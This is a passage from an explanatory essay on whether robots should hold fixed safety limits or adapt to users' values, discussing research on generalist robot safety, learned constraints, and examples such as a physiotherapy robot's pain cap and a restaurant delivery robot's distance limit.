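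An envelope is especially hard to define for a robot that can do many different jobs. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that engineers can describe physical safety as a set of states to avoid, such as collisions. But safety also depends on what things mean to people. A robot should not serve peanuts to someone with an allergy or leave a blanket on a heater, and no list could cover every such case. Sinha and colleagues therefore call for methods that learn these constraints from data. The learned constraints could have gaps, much like the missing goals in Milli and colleagues' simulation.

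Some users may deliberately misuse a robot, and a robot that adopted every user's values would adopt theirs too. Their misuse also makes obedience a less attractive fallback. Sinha and colleagues argue that developers should consider safety at every stage, from data collection to hardware, instead of adding it to a finished robot. They want training data to include failures and dangerous situations, but acknowledge that collecting it could put people at risk.

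### Whose values the limits express

Supporters of adaptation can reply that fixed limits also express someone's values. When the therapist caps the pain weight at 0.70, she is judging how much pain recovery is worth. A patient with a terminal illness may not live long enough to benefit from the exercises, so a weight of 0.8 could be reasonable for her, but the robot would still recommend a light session. The limits affect only people with unusual priorities, and a robot designed for the average user already serves those people worst.

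People disagree even about what feels safe. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a robot that delivers items to diners, some of whom are comfortable with it a foot or two away while others want more distance. Its method learns the safety limit from the user's corrections, using only the direction of each one, so the user doesn't have to judge how large a correction should be.

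This reply is strong when the person understands the risk and is the only one who bears it, but weaker when other people could get hurt. A diner can decide how close the robot comes to their own chair, but not to the next table. A robot can also learn the wrong limit from a careless correction. Designers could address both problems by setting a fixed minimum distance and letting each diner ask for more space.

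Adaptive robots also reflect their designers' values, because someone has to choose which goals the robot can learn. If those goals are only health and time, the robot will never adopt the player's concern for the families. An explicit limit at least gives people something specific to object to, if they know it exists and who set it. When the patient at 0.8 reaches the therapist's limit, the robot could tell her so and ask the therapist to reconsider it.
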